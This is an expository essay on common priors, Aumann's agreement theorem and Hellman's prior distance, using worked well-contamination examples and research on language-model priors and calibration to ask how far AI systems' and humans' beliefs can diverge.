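# Common priors and prior distance between AI systems and humans

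## Priors, evidence and what "a model's prior" can mean

In Bayesian theory, an agent's beliefs are probabilities, and evidence changes them by a fixed rule. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world before it sees the evidence in question, and its posterior is the updated set. Agents have a common prior when they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. Common priors interest economists because Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational agents who have one cannot knowingly disagree. The idea is also relevant to language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models learn largely from text that people wrote.

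### Updating on evidence

A state is a description of the world that specifies everything relevant to the question. For example, a village well may be contaminated, and a test strip turns red for 90% of contaminated wells and 10% of clean ones. There are four states, since the well is either contaminated or clean and the strip either turns red or doesn't. If Ruth puts the chance of contamination at 20% before anyone tests the well, her prior gives 18% to "contaminated, red" (90% of 20%), 2% to "contaminated, not red", 8% to "clean, red" and 72% to "clean, not red".

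The strip turns red. Bayes' rule amounts to striking out the states that the evidence excludes and rescaling the others so that they again add up to one. Ruth has 18% and 8% left, so her posterior for contamination is 18/26, or about 69%. The textbook formula describes the same operation:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis, $e$ is the evidence, and $P(e \mid h)$, the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. In terms of odds, the rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods. Ruth starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the well is contaminated. A red strip is nine times as likely if the well is contaminated as if it is clean, so her odds become 9 to 4.

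*Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) represents what each agent knows in the standard way, with an information partition. This divides the states into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same cell. Ruth has two cells, one with the red states and one with the others. Her neighbour Tom, who was away during the test, has a single cell with all four states. Each agent's posterior is their prior conditioned on the cell that contains the true state. The common-prior assumption is that everyone's posteriors come from the same prior in this way.

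A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. The partitions make this definition exact. Ruth and Tom's common-knowledge component contains the true state, every state that either of them cannot rule out, every state that either could not rule out if one of those were true, and so on until there are no new states to add. While Tom is away, the component contains all four states. If Ruth holds up the red strip in front of him, it shrinks to the two red ones.

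### Where disagreement comes from

Before Tom comes back, Ruth says 69% and he says 20%. They share a prior and differ only in information, so the disagreement goes away as soon as she shows him the strip. She may not even have to show him, because another person's differing opinion is itself valuable information, as the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) points out. If Tom knows Ruth's prior and how the strip works, he can infer from her 69% that it turned red.

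Suppose instead that Tom's prior for contamination was 5%. He looks at the red strip, updates correctly and arrives at 32%. He and Ruth still disagree, even though they have all the same evidence.

Or suppose that Tom started at 20% like Ruth but thinks these strips are poor and turn red in over half of all clean wells. He arrives at 31%. He and Ruth read the same evidence differently. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026), a model of learning in networks, calls an agent's view of how probable each signal would be under each hypothesis an "interpretation". Halpern and Kets study a related case, in which agents attach different meanings to the same sign. For example, one person takes a smile as friendly and another as concealed contempt. They show that such agents can "agree to disagree" even with a common prior.

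| State | Ruth | Tom, lower prior | Tom, different reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, red | 18% | 4.5% | 18% |
| Contaminated, not red | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Clean, red | 8% | 9.5% | 40% |
| Clean, not red | 72% | 85.5% | 40% |
| Posterior for contamination after a red strip | 69% | 32% | 31% |

An observer who hears only the final answers could hardly tell the two Toms apart, but more evidence would show the difference. If a second, independent strip also turns red, Ruth goes to 95%, the Tom with the lower prior to 81%, and the Tom who distrusts the strips to only 45%. So anyone who wants to know why a person and a model disagree has to watch how they update as well as ask them what they think.

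The table also shows that the distinction between priors and readings depends partly on how the states are defined. Once the states include the evidence, a different view of the strip is a different prior over the four states. Halpern and Kets prove a similar result for ambiguous signs. Any model with a common prior and differing interpretations has an equivalent with one interpretation and differing priors, but the reverse is not always true.

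A more radical objection is that priors may never really differ. *The Complexity of Agreement* asks what could have caused two people's priors to differ, perhaps different friends or kindergarten teachers. But those are life experiences, and experience is evidence. On this view, the two people started with the same prior and conditioned it on different experiences. The objection is fair, and it shows that "prior" is a relative term. An agent's prior depends on where one draws the line between the starting point and the evidence, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine where that line goes. There is no obvious place to draw it for a person, but there are several for a language model because developers build it in stages.

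### How developers train a language model

Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and set those values at random. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict text, but on examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning, or a similar method, then makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scores may come from human preferences,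 as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

### Three things called a model's prior

Researchers use "the model's prior" to mean something different at each of these stages, and the differences matter a good deal when comparing models with people.

Before training, a network has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some hypotheses over others. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that every learning algorithm needs one to "fill the gaps" between its training examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured it as a literal prior. They took small networks that map each of 128 possible inputs to 0 or 1. There are $2^{128}$ such functions. The prior probability of a function $f$ is the chance that the network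 computes $f$ when its parameters are drawn at random, and the team estimated it from $10^8$ draws. For a common type of network it falls off roughly as

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ measures how long a description $f$ needs and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Simple functions get vastly more than their share. Even in a network whose bias they had deliberately weakened, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average one. Without any such bias learning fails: when they fixed the right answers on 64 inputs and picked at random among the functions that fit, the result was no better than chance on the other 64. Those were small networks of the plainest design, but *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) lists several studies that find a simplicity bias in transformers, the design behind language models.

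An untrained network's prior is a distribution over rules from inputs to outputs. It has no direct human counterpart, because the network does not yet assign probabilities to anything in the world, such as whether a well is contaminated. One could compare this prior with whatever infants bring to learning by giving both learners the same few examples and seeing which rule each picks up. That would show how the two differ as learners, but it would be little help in predicting whether a trained model and an adult will disagree.

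A base model has a prior in a different sense, which goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Picture each training document as the product of a hidden concept, such as "short biographies that give a name, then a nationality". Some concepts are commoner than others in the training text, and their frequencies form a prior. The prompt is evidence about which concept is at work, so the model's prediction should be an average over concepts, weighted by their posterior:

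$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likely word to follow "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because the earlier sentences give nationalities. Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of prediction identifies the right concept as examples accumulate, for artificial text and a model that fits its training distribution exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that pretraining builds a shortcut that approximates the output of Bayes' rule and includes the assumptions of the training mixture. A real model does not store an explicit list of concepts and their probabilities.

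In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 variants of a prompt like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probability they gave to "heads". Every model favoured heads. Those without instruction tuning (the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions) stayed at about 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different bias for the coin. Including a sequence of flips in the prompt worked much better than stating the bias. Three flips brought one model's predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although a hundred did not close the gap entirely. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the models' poor priors and less to faulty updating. But they also found that a rule that gives older flips less weight matched the models better than standard Bayesian updating.

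Other tests provide evidence against the Bayesian picture. A Bayesian who now gives heads a 70% probability must expect, on average, to still give it 70% after seeing the next flip. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck and colleagues checked language models against this condition in 2024, found violations, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) also warns that a low average loss does not show that a model behaves as a Bayesian. It seems safest to treat the base model's prior as a summary of its behaviour that is accurate in some settings but not in others.

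A second difficulty is that a base model's probabilities are about text. A model that gives "heads" 70% may be forecasting very well what English writers put next, but a person who knew the same fact about writers would still give the coin a 50% chance of landing heads. This difficulty is less serious for factual questions than one might fear. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, so when the most common answer made up 70% of the sample, it was right about 70% of the time. They propose that this happens because a model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time could predict text better by lowering its confidence, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements.

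Post-training often breaks this calibration, so a finished assistant's probabilities have to be distinguished from those of its base model. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models of one lineage. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences between responses, which was poorly calibrated. Reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring answers, whether or not the probabilities a model gives its answers match their chances of being right. An assistant can also have more than one probability for the same answer. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), earlier work found that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that such models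 are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

Two papers tested whether the probabilities an assistant states are related to its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model was using, the decision would add no information about the true diagnosis. It did add some, but not much in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, one inferred number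 per case predicted most of the variation in both the stated probabilities and the decisions. For weaker models, it predicted much less. This is decent evidence that strong assistants have something that works like a degree of belief, at least on yes-or-no questions like these. Smolin and Wilder also found that it shifts as a model reasons, so it matters whether one asks before or after the reasoning.

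These are the probabilities to compare with a person's prior. One can ask the model and the person the same question before either has seen the evidence, then compare the numbers they state or the bets they take. With a base model, one can make a rougher comparison using prompts where the next word amounts to an answer. One can also infer a prior from answers, as cognitive scientists do with people. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, treat the log odds in a model's answer as the sum of a fixed prior term, a term for the evidence in the prompt, and noise, and solve for the prior. In one test, they gave models random strings of letters and asked how far along the alphabet someone had shifted them to make a cipher. The strings carried no evidence for any of the 26 shifts, but each model had its own marked preferences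 among them. The method doesn't assume that a model is Bayesian internally, just as it doesn't assume this of a person.

The question is how far a language model's probabilities are from people's before either has seen the relevant evidence, and whether they are close enough to keep their disagreements small.

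## What the common prior does in the agreement theorems

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves the agreement theorem, which is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have completely different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence was. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought the mathematics trivial. The proof takes only a few lines and uses the common prior at just one point.

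### The proof

Let $A$ be the event, $p$ the shared prior, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the two agents' posteriors for $A$. Let $P$ be their common-knowledge component. $P$ consists of whole cells of agent 1's partition, because any state that agent 1 cannot tell apart from a state in $P$ is also in $P$. Label those cells $P_1, P_2, \dots$. Since it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior is $q_1$, agent 1 would have that posterior in every one of them:

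$$p(A \cap P_j) = q_1\, p(P_j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

Adding these equations gives $p(A \cap P) = q_1\, p(P)$. The same steps with agent 2's cells give $p(A \cap P) = q_2\, p(P)$. The left-hand sides are equal, so $q_1 = q_2$.

Only that last step uses the common prior. If the agents have different priors $p_1$ and $p_2$, the adding-up still works, but it gives

$$q_1 = p_1(A \mid P), \qquad q_2 = p_2(A \mid P)$$

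and these can differ. So once two agents' posteriors are common knowledge, their private evidence no longer explains any disagreement. Each of them has the posterior they would have reached from $P$ alone, and whatever gap remains is a gap between their priors.

### A conversation with nine states

Suppose that exactly one of nine wells on an estate is contaminated. Wells 3 and 4 supply the school, and Ruth and Tom want to know how likely it is that the school's water is contaminated. Both start by considering each well equally likely to be the contaminated one. Ruth then learns which field that well is in (wells 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 to 9), and Tom learns which pump it is on (wells 1 to 4, 5 to 8, or 9 alone). Each knows what kind of thing the other has learned. The contaminated well is in fact number 1.

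Ruth knows that it is well 1, 2 or 3, so her probability for the school is 1/3. Tom knows that it is well 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his probability is 1/2. Before either speaks, each can work out the other's answer. Wells 1, 2 and 3 are all on the first pump, so Ruth knows that Tom's answer is 1/2. Tom knows that Ruth has learned "first field" or "second field", and her answer is 1/3 in both cases.

So they disagree and both know it, even with a common prior. This is consistent with the theorem because their answers are not yet common knowledge. As far as Tom knows, the bad well could be number 4. In that case Ruth would think it might be 5 or 6, and if it were, Tom's answer would be 0. So Tom can't be sure that Ruth knows his answer. Aumann used a four-state example to show the same thing, that knowing each other's posteriors is not enough to guarantee agreement.

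Ruth first says 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that the bad well is not in the third field. Tom says 1/2, which rules out wells 5 and 6, since he would have said 0 for either. Ruth says 1/3 again, and this changes Tom's mind. If the bad well were number 4, she would have said 1, because it is the only well left in the second field. Tom therefore rules out well 4 and moves to 1/3.

Now suppose that only Tom's prior changes, to 2/10 for well 3 and 1/10 for each of the others. Ruth's prior is still even, and each knows the other's prior.

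| Speaker | Both have the even prior | Tom gives well 3 double weight | Wells that the announcements leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 to 6 |
| Tom | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1 to 4 |
| Ruth | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| Tom | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 to 3 |

The announcements rule out the same wells as before, and at the end Ruth and Tom again have exactly the same information, but Ruth's probability is 1/3 and Tom's is 1/2. Both know these probabilities, and each knows that the other knows them. Further announcements change nothing, even though neither has made a mistake in updating.

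Not every difference in priors has this effect. If Tom had given the double weight to well 7 instead, both would have finished at 1/3, because the conversation rules out well 7. The final probabilities depend on the relative weights each prior gives to the states still open at the end.

### How long agreement takes

A nine-state conversation is over in four announcements. In real disputes the states are far too many to list, so perhaps honest people disagree simply because they would have to talk for years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson began with roughly this conjecture and ended up refuting it in *The Complexity of Agreement*. Suppose that two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. They will agree to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of messages of order

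$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of states. Agreeing within ten percentage points with 90% probability takes on the order of a thousand messages, even if each message is a two-bit summary instead of an exact estimate. The probability is over the prior, so the conversation can take longer in some states.

Suppose that Alice announces her estimate and Bob updates on it. Bob now knows everything that can be inferred from her estimate, plus his own evidence. Averaged over the states in which Alice would have announced that number, his new estimate must equal hers, so the average of his squared estimate exceeds the average of her squared estimate by the average squared gap between them. If they are still more than $\varepsilon$ apart with probability at least $\delta$, that increase is at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The same thing happens when Bob speaks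 and Alice updates. But an average squared estimate can't exceed 1, so there can be at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such increases. The argument requires both agents to take these averages with the same prior, because otherwise Bob's new estimates need not average out to Alice's.

It also implies that each person should expect the other's next estimate to equal, on average, their own current one. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives a 5% chance that anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. If Alice has heard this and still says 90%, she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Hardly anyone expects this of a real person. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, report that people can reliably predict whether the other person's estimate will be higher or lower than their own, both in ordinary life and in laboratory experiments.

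Aaronson concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that attention should return to where prior differences come from. That seems right for communication but less convincing for computation. Aaronson found a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate the Bayesian conversation, and the time this takes also does not depend on the number of states. But that time is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is a billion for the same ten-point, 90% target. He accepts that the procedure is not practical.

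### What finitely many levels of belief can reveal

At the start of their first conversation, Ruth and Tom had a common prior, disagreed, and knew that they disagreed. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, showed that a common prior allows many such disagreements. The result covers any model with finitely many states in which the agents have different priors that give positive probability to the same states. For any number $N$, there is another model, with a common prior, in which the agents have the same beliefs as in the first model, the same beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to $N$ levels.

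Lipman's example is an asset that is worth either 1 or 2. The owner gives the low value a probability of 2/3, a possible buyer gives it 1/3, and neither has any private information, so this is purely a difference in priors. The owner expects the asset to be worth 4/3 and the buyer expects 5/3, so both would be glad to trade at 3/2. To imitate their beliefs up to two levels with a common prior, make four copies of each value, L1 to L4 and H1 to H4. Treat all eight as equally likely and give the agents these partitions:

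- Owner: {L1, L2, H1}, {L3, L4, H2}, {H3, H4}
- Buyer: {L1, H1, H2}, {L2, H3, H4}, {L3, L4}

Let the true state be L1. The owner's cell has two low states and one high state, so the owner gives the low value probability 2/3. The buyer's cell has one low state and two high states, so the buyer gives it 1/3. The buyer would give it 1/3 in every state the owner thinks possible, so the owner is certain of the buyer's opinion. Likewise, the buyer is certain of the owner's opinion. The imitation fails only at the third level, because the owner thinks L2 possible, where the buyer would think H3 or H4 possible, and in those states the owner would be sure that the value is high. With eight copies of each value, the imitation fails at the fourth level.

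Two agents can report what they think, what they think the other thinks, and so on for any finite number of rounds, and their answers may still be compatible with a common prior. The exception is when an agent believes that another may be completely certain of something false, since this violates shared support. The two models differ only in what is common knowledge, which a conversation like Ruth and Tom's produces. Lipman also warns against concluding that common priors hardly matter, because two models can match to a very high level of beliefs about beliefs and still lead to quite different behaviour. For example, a trade may take place in one but not in the other.

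If a person and a language model give different answers to a question, they may just have different information, even if both know that their answers differ. To attribute the difference to their priors, a researcher has to make sure that they have the same evidence, or let them talk until neither changes their answer.

### Should rational agents have the same prior?

The view that people should share a common prior is known as the Harsanyi doctrine, after the economist John Harsanyi. He argued in 1968 that people have no rational basis for different probabilities unless their information differs. Most economic models of people with different information adopt this assumption. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each decision-maker.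 Aumann's answer was that utilities express tastes, and it makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be, but people sensibly ask experts for probabilities.

The agreement theorem implies that rational people with a common prior cannot publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Morris described this as perhaps the most compelling argument against assuming a common prior. Aumann had raised the point in the original paper but did not think it conclusive, because people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias, and then they do not take each other's posteriors at face value.

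Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies differently, arguing that the proof assumes more than a common prior. The proof uses the same $p$ when it sums over every cell in the component, which requires common knowledge of which prior the agents share and that everyone updates on it by Bayes' rule. Lederman constructs models in which two agents have the same prior and update correctly, but publicly disagree because one of these further conditions fails. The scientists and jurors who still disagree after long discussion may be in this position. Persistent disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of different priors, and it should be weakest for agents who know little about how the other thinks.

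Cowen and Hanson put more weight on the common prior. They point out that many of the theorem's other assumptions can be relaxed without much effect. For example, if agents are very confident of each other's opinions rather than certain, the theorem still allows only a small disagreement. But agents with different priors can disagree however much else they have in common. Cowen and Hanson also explain why few people would accept every prior as rational. Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so if any prior is acceptable, almost any belief is too. If we even treated the same person on Monday and Tuesday as two agents with different priors, almost any sequence of opinions would count as rational. Most people want some constraint on priors, but they disagree about how strong it should be.

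A more basic objection is that the assumption may not mean anything. In many situations the agents have always had private information. An economist can observe only their current beliefs, and works backwards to a prior that would have produced them. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul argued that if the prior is only a reconstruction, the "prior stage" is meaningless, and so is the claim that everyone had the same prior at that stage. If the prior stage is supposed to be real, he argued, the view is no longer Bayesian. Aumann replied the same year, restating the principle that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, considers Aumann's defence purely formal.

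Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, tried to give the assumption a meaning that does not depend on any earlier stage. This is possible because, as Lipman explains, the agents' complete beliefs about beliefs, through infinitely many levels, determine whether a common prior could have produced them. These beliefs could have come from a common prior if and only if the agents have no common knowledge of disagreement, where "disagreement" has a broad sense that amounts to a bet they would all accept.

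That is a good answer to Gul, but it shifts the question slightly, from the agents' historical priors, the ones they actually started from, to whether some common prior fits their beliefs. In the first conversation, Tom could have started with half his probability on well 9 and a sixteenth on each of the others. He would have given the same answers, because he learned at the outset whether the well was number 9. His beliefs and Ruth's would still have fitted a common prior, although their historical priors were far apart. Only this fit matters for predicting whether two agents will disagree about these wells. Their historical priors would matter if they got different information, or if we asked whether either agent was entitled to their prior.

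### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, takes up that last question. Imagine two astronomers who have the same data. One gives a 70% probability to the universe being infinite and the other gives 30%, and they put this down to their priors. Hanson wants to know how each of them thinks they came to have the prior they have. A standard model has no way to pose the question, because in such a model everyone's prior is common knowledge and nobody can be uncertain about it. So Hanson imagines an earlier version of each agent, who does not yet know which priors nature will hand out. The probabilities of this earlier version are the agent's pre-prior, $q_i$. Pre-priors may differ from agent to agent. Hanson's one requirement, which he calls pre-rationality, is that learning who received which prior should take an agent from their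 pre-prior to exactly the prior they received:

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

Given the actual assignment of priors, the first astronomer's pre-prior must put 70% on an infinite universe. If the two priors had been swapped, the first astronomer would have received the 30% one, so conditional on a swap the same pre-prior must put 30% on an infinite universe. The first astronomer must therefore believe that the odds of the actual assignment over the swapped one are higher if the universe is infinite than if it is finite. The second astronomer must believe the reverse. Each must think that their own prior tracks the truth and that the other's, beyond any correlation with their own, does not. If either thought that a swap was unrelated to the size of the universe, their pre-prior would have to give an infinite universe the same probability under both assignments, and the two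 priors would have to be equal. Pre-rational agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same prior.

Hanson thinks that most people can't honestly claim such special origins. Suppose you inherited a gene for optimism and your sister did not. By Mendel's rules, which of you got the gene was random and had nothing to do with whether optimism is warranted. In a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he compares this to learning that someone put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, which you would probably want to change back.

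Wei Dai, who writes about rationality and decision theory, tested the argument on an artificial agent. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski recounts the example in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot's prior probability of heads on other coins will be 2/3 or 1/3. The robot gets the 2/3 prior and then learns how the programmer chose it. To be pre-rational, it would have to believe that other coins are more likely to land heads when the programmer's coin gives it the 2/3 prior. But it knows that the coins are independent, so no pre-prior can satisfy the condition, even though the robot violates no law of probability.

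Wei Dai drew two criticisms from this. First, pre-rationality seems to require believing that whatever created you was rational, a belief that is often false. Someone who sensibly thinks "if a lunatic had programmed me, I would have lunatic beliefs" fails the condition. Second, Hanson doesn't say what the robot should do about its predicament. Hanson replied that the condition is about taking into account the information in how you were created, and has little to do with whether your creator was in fact rational. He also thought it reasonable to propose one constraint on rationality without having a procedure for becoming rational from any starting point.

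Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot, and compares it to an agent whose memory a cosmic ray has altered. A well-designed agent that found evidence of the damage would repair its beliefs. It also seems reasonable for two people to average their beliefs if they discover that they differ only because of genetic chance. But Demski can't say what general rule would justify these revisions, and doubts that a condition on pre-priors can constrain agents who don't have any. Demski's assessment seems the fairest so far. Hanson's argument gives reason to be uneasy about keeping a prior that one knows came from irrelevant chance, but it doesn't show which prior to adopt instead.

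Hanson's argument is also limited when applied to people and AI systems, because it relies on symmetry. You and your sister got your genes through the same random process, but a person's childhood and a language model's pretraining are different processes, and one might be better at producing accurate priors on a given subject. Hanson allows that a prior may depend on attitudes that are average for the species without violating pre-rationality, and claims only that this cannot justify differences within a species. So a person and a model could have different priors and both be pre-rational, provided that they also disagree about whose origins were more reliable.

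## How prior distance is measured and what it bounds

Agents with different priors may agree about nearly everything, or they may disagree widely. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of how far the agents' beliefs are from having come from a common prior, and a theorem that uses this measure to limit how much they can disagree. The game theorist Ziv Hellman provided both by extending an older result about betting.

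### Common priors and bets

At the end of the conversation where Tom had started with double weight on well 3, only wells 1 to 3 could still be the contaminated one. Ruth gave well 3 a probability of 1/3 and Tom gave it 1/2. Suppose Ruth sells Tom a ticket for £5 that pays £12 if well 3 is contaminated. Tom values the ticket at £6 and Ruth expects to pay out £4 on average, so each expects to gain £1, and this is common knowledge between them.

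In this literature, a bet is any set of payments among the agents that sums to zero in every state. The no-betting theorem, which Morris proved for finite state spaces, is that a common prior exists if and only if there is no bet from which every agent expects to gain in every state. Aumann's theorem covers the special case of a bet on a single event.

Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, gave a one-page proof that agents have a common prior exactly when no bet gives all of them a positive expected gain whatever their information. An agent has one posterior for each cell of their information partition. The priors compatible with these posteriors are all their weighted averages, where the weights are the prior probabilities of the cells. A common prior is one that belongs to every agent's set of compatible priors. If one exists, the agents' expected gains from a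 bet, averaged over that prior, must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. If two agents' sets don't overlap, a flat surface separates them. This means each state can be assigned a number so that the average is positive under all of the first agent's compatible priors and negative under all of the second's. If the number is what the second agent pays the first in that state, both would accept the bet. Samet extends the argument to any number of agents.

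### Hellman's definition

Where no common prior exists, the sets of compatible priors fail to meet, and one can ask by how much they miss. Hellman (2013), in *Almost Common Priors*, takes one compatible prior $x_i$ from each agent's set $P_i$ and looks for a single distribution $p$ that is as close as possible to all of them. The prior distance is the smallest achievable total of the L1 distances, divided by the number of agents $n$:

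$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\,\min_{x_i \in P_i,\; p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - p \rVert_1$$

With two agents, the smallest total is the L1 distance between their closest compatible priors. Dividing by two gives the total variation distance between those priors, so $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1. $\delta$ is zero exactly when a common prior exists.

The definition doesn't mention the priors the agents actually started from. Hellman's example has eight states and two agents whose historical priors differ a good deal.

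| Probability of each state | States 1 to 4 | States 5 and 6 | States 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's historical prior | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2's historical prior | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Uniform prior | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The L1 distance between the historical priors is 0.39. Agent 1 learns which of the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} contains the true state, and agent 2 learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each agent's historical prior gives equal probability to the states within each of their own cells, so each agent considers all the states in the cell they learned equally likely. Both agents would have these same posteriors if they had started from the uniform prior, so the prior distance is 0. They could not publicly disagree about any event, whatever they learned about each other's opinions.

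Hellman concludes that one is better off ignoring historical priors. Hellman and Pintér, who extend the theory to infinite state spaces in *Charges and Bets*, also warn that the actual history may mislead. But, as with the wells, the history matters again if the agents' information changes. If both had learned only that the true state was 4 or 5, agent 1 would have given state 5 a probability of 1/2, and agent 2 would have given it 3/4. Agent 2's figure can't be worked out from its posteriors, because states 4 and 5 are in different cells and the posteriors don't preserve the relative weights of the cells. Prior distance therefore measures the disagreement that the agents' current beliefs and information can support, and does not predict what they would conclude from quite different evidence.

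### The limit on disagreement

Hellman's main theorem is a quantitative version of the no-betting theorem. The prior distance is greater than $\delta$ if and only if there is a bet in which each agent's best and worst payoffs are at most 2 apart and every agent expects, in every state, to gain more than $\delta$. So the prior distance is the largest expected gain that a bet of this size can offer to everyone at once. For Ruth and Tom's three wells it will turn out to be 1/6. Their ticket has payoffs £12 apart, six times the size in the theorem, so the most that both can expect to gain from such a bet is £1, and their ticket achieves this maximum.

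If two agents have prior distance $\delta$ and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities differ by at most $\delta$. If their expectations of some other quantity are common knowledge, those expectations differ by at most $2\delta$ times the quantity's largest absolute value. When $\delta = 0$, the agents must agree, which is Aumann's theorem.

The result about probabilities has a short proof. As in the proof of Aumann's theorem, agent 1 gives the event the same probability, $q_1$, in every cell. All of agent 1's compatible priors are averages of its posteriors in those cells, so they also give the event probability $q_1$. Likewise, all of agent 2's compatible priors give it $q_2$. The total variation distance between the two agents' closest compatible priors is $\delta$, so $q_1$ and $q_2$ differ by at most $\delta$.

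The actual gap can be smaller than the limit. Ruth gives well 1 a probability of 1/3 and Tom gives it 1/4, a gap of 1/12. Both would also consider an even-money bet on well 1 against well 2 fair. In the earlier *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Hellman (2007) identified one pair of compatible priors that gives the exact gap for any quantity whose expectations are common knowledge. The two priors in this pair agree on the total weight of each cell in both agents' partitions. The single number $\delta$ is less informative than the pair, but it covers every event at once.

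A limit on gains as a share of the stakes still allows large gains if the stakes are unlimited. Hellman answers that people have budgets and dislike risk. If $\delta$ is below one in a billion, two people who both expect to gain more than a few pennies may have to stake billions of dollars in some states.

The theorem also needs exact common knowledge, which people rarely have. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, relax this requirement but keep the common prior. They suppose that each agent's information almost picks out some event, and that the agents' posteriors lie within stated ranges almost everywhere in it. These assumptions limit how far apart the two posteriors can be, and the limit depends on how close both approximations are and how wide the ranges are. A bound for a person and a language model that have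 talked for a while would probably have to allow for both different priors and imperfect knowledge of each other's views.

### One component at a time

Hellman's limit applies within a single common-knowledge component, and for convenience he assumes that the whole state space is one component. Ruth and Tom's conversation shows the problem that arises when there is more than one. Before they learn anything, each has a single cell of nine wells, and the only compatible prior is the one they started with. The L1 distance between their two priors is 0.178, so the prior distance is half of that, 0.089.

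By the end, the component containing the true state is {1, 2, 3}. Ruth's posterior there is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and Tom's is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The L1 distance between them is 1/3, and the prior distance is 1/6. The prior distance equals the gap between their final probabilities for the school and is nearly twice what it was at the start.

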